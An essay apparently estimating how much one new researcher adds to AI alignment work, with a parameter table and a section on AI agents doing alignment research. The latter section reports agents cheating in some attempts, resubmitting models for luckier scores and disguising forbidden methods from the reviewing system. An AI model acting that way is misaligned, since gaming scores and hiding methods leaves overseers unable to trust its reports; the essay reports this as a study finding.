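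An error in the estimate of the field's size changes the mean contribution but not necessarily the ratio of marginal to mean. If the field has 2,000 people instead of 1,000, the mean is half as large for the same total output. If output is a power function of the field's size with exponent λ, a newcomer still adds λ times the mean.

In McAleese's model, technical staff grow by 21 percent a year, which would double the field in a little over three and a half years. The true rate may well be higher, because the model uses each organisation's 2025 size for every year since its founding. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010.

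### The estimate

Besides joining a field of a certain size, a newcomer may be more or less able than average, may do work that someone else would have done, and may cause harm. Combining these gives

net contribution ÷ mean contribution = λ × q × (1 − d) − h,

where q is the newcomer's expected ability relative to the field's average, d is the share of the newcomer's work that someone else would have done anyway, and h is any harm, as a fraction of the mean contribution. The inputs in the table are illustrations, not measurements.

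| | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Returns parameter, λ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Relative ability, q | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share others would have done, d | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Contribution without harm | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Contribution if h is 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.50 |

The pessimistic inputs are each moderate discounts, but multiplying the three leaves only a tenth of the mean. The result also depends heavily on the person. With the same λ of 0.4, someone who is 1.5 times as able as average and does work that few others would do (d = 0.1) adds 0.54 of the mean. A field with steeply falling returns can therefore still benefit a lot from particular people.

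Subtracting all of h assumes that the harm would not have happened without the newcomer. If someone else would have taken the post and caused half of the harm, only the other half should be subtracted. In the pessimistic case, h then falls from 0.15 to 0.075 and the result is slightly positive, at 0.025.

### Choosing the inputs

Nobody has measured λ for alignment research. In other fields, researchers cannot use the economic trends described earlier to separate λ from the effect of past discoveries on new ones, and the best studies of migration and dismissal concern mathematicians and German university scientists. People can still use the halving question to check whether they believe the value they have chosen. If λ is 0.4, half the field would produce 76 percent as much as the whole field, and if λ is 0.8, it would produce 57 percent as much.

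The relationship may also be less regular than a power function. One commenter on the 2022 estimate pointed out that even a researcher a hundred times better than everyone else might fail alone, while an organisation of such people might succeed. If alignment needs a team of some minimum size, the people who bring the team up to that size could each add more than the mean.

Using a λ estimated in another field can easily count low ability twice. Suppose a field grows from 100 to 200 researchers, the newcomers are half as able as the original members, and the true λ is 0.8. Quality-adjusted labour rises by 50 percent and output by 38 percent. An economist who counted heads would attribute that 38 percent to a doubling of researchers and conclude that λ is 0.47. That figure already reflects the newcomers' lower ability, so multiplying it by a q of 0.5 would give 0.23, about half of what the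 newcomers added on average.

Duplication can also be counted twice. λ is already lower if researchers often solve the same problems, so d should cover only what would have happened to this newcomer's post or project without them.

The closest evidence for q is Ekerdt and Wu's estimate for American research as a whole, which implied about 0.28 for someone only just able enough for college and 0.95 for a graduate recruited from other work. Most alignment recruits could get other skilled jobs, and many of the field's training fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Both facts suggest that q is closer to 0.95, although selectors can't reliably judge people with short track records.

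If newcomers are as good on average as their predecessors, q is 1 for a newcomer nobody knows anything about, no matter how little the median researcher contributes.

The evidence on d conflicts. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but few have the necessary skills, and those who do often get several offers. There is often a large gap between the best candidate and the next, and some posts are hard to fill. If a post would otherwise stay empty, d is close to 0. But 80,000 Hours encourages people to enter the field, and its evidence comes mostly from conversations with the organisations that are hiring.

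The number of people in training suggests a higher d for junior researchers. The training organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Growth of 21 percent would add only about 130 posts to the 620 technical posts in McAleese's count. Even if the field were three times as large, there would be about five fellows for each new post. Some fellows are probably in more than one programme, and others will replace people who leave, so competition is less severe than these figures imply. MATS also reports that about 80 percent of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety, although it is one of the most prestigious programmes.

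People who can supervise others seem much scarcer. Employers who are short of experienced researchers favour juniors who need little guidance, and turn away others who might have become useful with help. An experienced research manager may let an organisation like this hire several people it would otherwise have rejected. For such a manager, d is probably low and q could be well above 1, even if they are not an outstanding researcher.

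We have the least evidence about h. The guesses from MATS in the previous section imply that the harm is at most about 1 percent of the benefit, but they leave out safety research that itself speeds up AI.

A newcomer can also do harm by taking up colleagues' time. Suppose λ is 0.4 and a supervisor three times as able as average gives up an eighth of their working time to train a newcomer. The field then loses 0.4 × 3 × 0.125, or 0.15 of the mean. In the pessimistic case, that makes the newcomer a net loss for as long as they need that much help, even if they have no effect on the pace of AI.

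### A tenth of what?

The estimate is the ratio of a newcomer's contribution to the mean, so even 0.10 could justify a career if the mean is large. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone without alignment research, and a 10 percent chance that a field of 1,000 researchers would prevent this if it were going to happen. The field then reduces the risk by one percentage point, and the mean contribution is a thousandth of a percentage point. A newcomer who adds a tenth of that reduces the risk by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives on average in a world of eight billion people. If the field's chance of preventing the disaster were only 0.001 percent, the same newcomer would save 0.8 of a life on average.

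Changing the assumption about returns can change the mean as well as the ratio. The reader who corrected the 2022 estimate suggested that each doubling of total research effort might remove a fixed share of the remaining risk, perhaps 5 to 10 percent. If disaster is certain with one researcher, a field of 1,000 would then have a 40 to 65 percent chance of averting it. One more person would add only about a tenth of the mean, but that is still about 0.005 percentage points, half of the original uncorrected estimate. The reader had also expected the results to be similar but somewhat smaller.

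The study of science cannot provide the mean contribution of an alignment researcher. Citations show how a field's attention is divided, and audits show how often studies have avoidable faults, but neither measures how much alignment research reduces the risk from AI. Some critics suspect that efforts to build the field have done more harm than good. If that is true of the field's research, the mean contribution is negative, and multiplying it by 0.10 gives a small harm instead of a small benefit.

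### When AI systems do the research

All of these inputs could change quickly if AI systems can do alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known faults of language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

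For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small language model for about half an hour, and shared their results. A separate system tested the trained models on three to five public benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. A method's combined score was zero unless it improved every benchmark, and the system rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

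The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of these, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

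Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical chance error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. The human participants also may not have been the strongest researchers in the field.

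The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues put an agent's cost at about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that train the models, and paid the human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, and an idea that takes a human researcher eight hours costs $1,200.

This could greatly raise d for routine work. A newcomer who looks for training methods that improve scores on existing benchmarks will increasingly do what agents would have done anyway. In the optimistic case, raising d from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces the newcomer's contribution from 0.65 to 0.07 of the mean.

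The agents could do this work only because someone had already built a way to measure each fault. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare faults may have no benchmark, and that some may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, which makes each experiment slow. They also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Most often an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but some tried to disguise forbidden methods from the system that reviewed their plans. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt, though Chen and colleagues warn that agents that pursue high scores more aggressively could be harder to catch. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

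### Whether human expertise adds or multiplies

A 2025 forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes two ways human and AI research might combine. In the additive model, alignment requires a certain amount of research and it doesn't matter who does it, so one more human researcher matters little if AI systems will soon do most of it. In the multiplicative model, people direct AI systems and judge their results, so anything that improves people's understanding makes all of the AI research more useful.

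Suppose 1,000 people do 1,000 units of research and AI systems do another 9,000. In the additive model, one more person raises the total of 10,000 by one unit, or 0.01 percent. If output is instead proportional to human effort multiplied by AI effort, one more person raises it by 0.1 percent, ten times as much.

Chen and colleagues gave each of 30 new groups of agents one of the human ideas as a starting point and compared them with 30 groups that chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, which counts against the multiplicative model for this kind of problem. But human judgement has little to add when a benchmark shows which method works, so the result may not apply to problems where good research is hard to tell from bad. The multiplicative model is more plausible there. One person who replied to the forum post could get value from language models only on questions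 they had almost answered themselves, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

The agents in both sets had also read the same published research, so the experiment did not test whether they needed human ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used versions of one approach built on a published human idea. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review from one sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 percent, though a single run is weak evidence. A researcher who publishes a new approach may therefore contribute through many automated projects, even if the agents don't need the researcher to supervise them.

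Another commenter on the forum post doubted that expert supervision would stay scarce for long. They expected the main constraint to be whether people could safely use the most capable AI systems. They recommended working on ways to monitor and control those systems, because this would help research on every other problem. The post's author objected that nobody can yet measure how much such work reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and that finding out would require progress in basic research.

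A further reply recommended that people now work on making it safe to use AI for research, on problems that AI will be slow to help with (such as policy and very conceptual questions), and on problems that a few years of human effort could make solvable by AI systems. For someone who succeeds at the last of these, d might be low even if AI systems later do almost all of the remaining work, provided those systems could not have started without that person's results.
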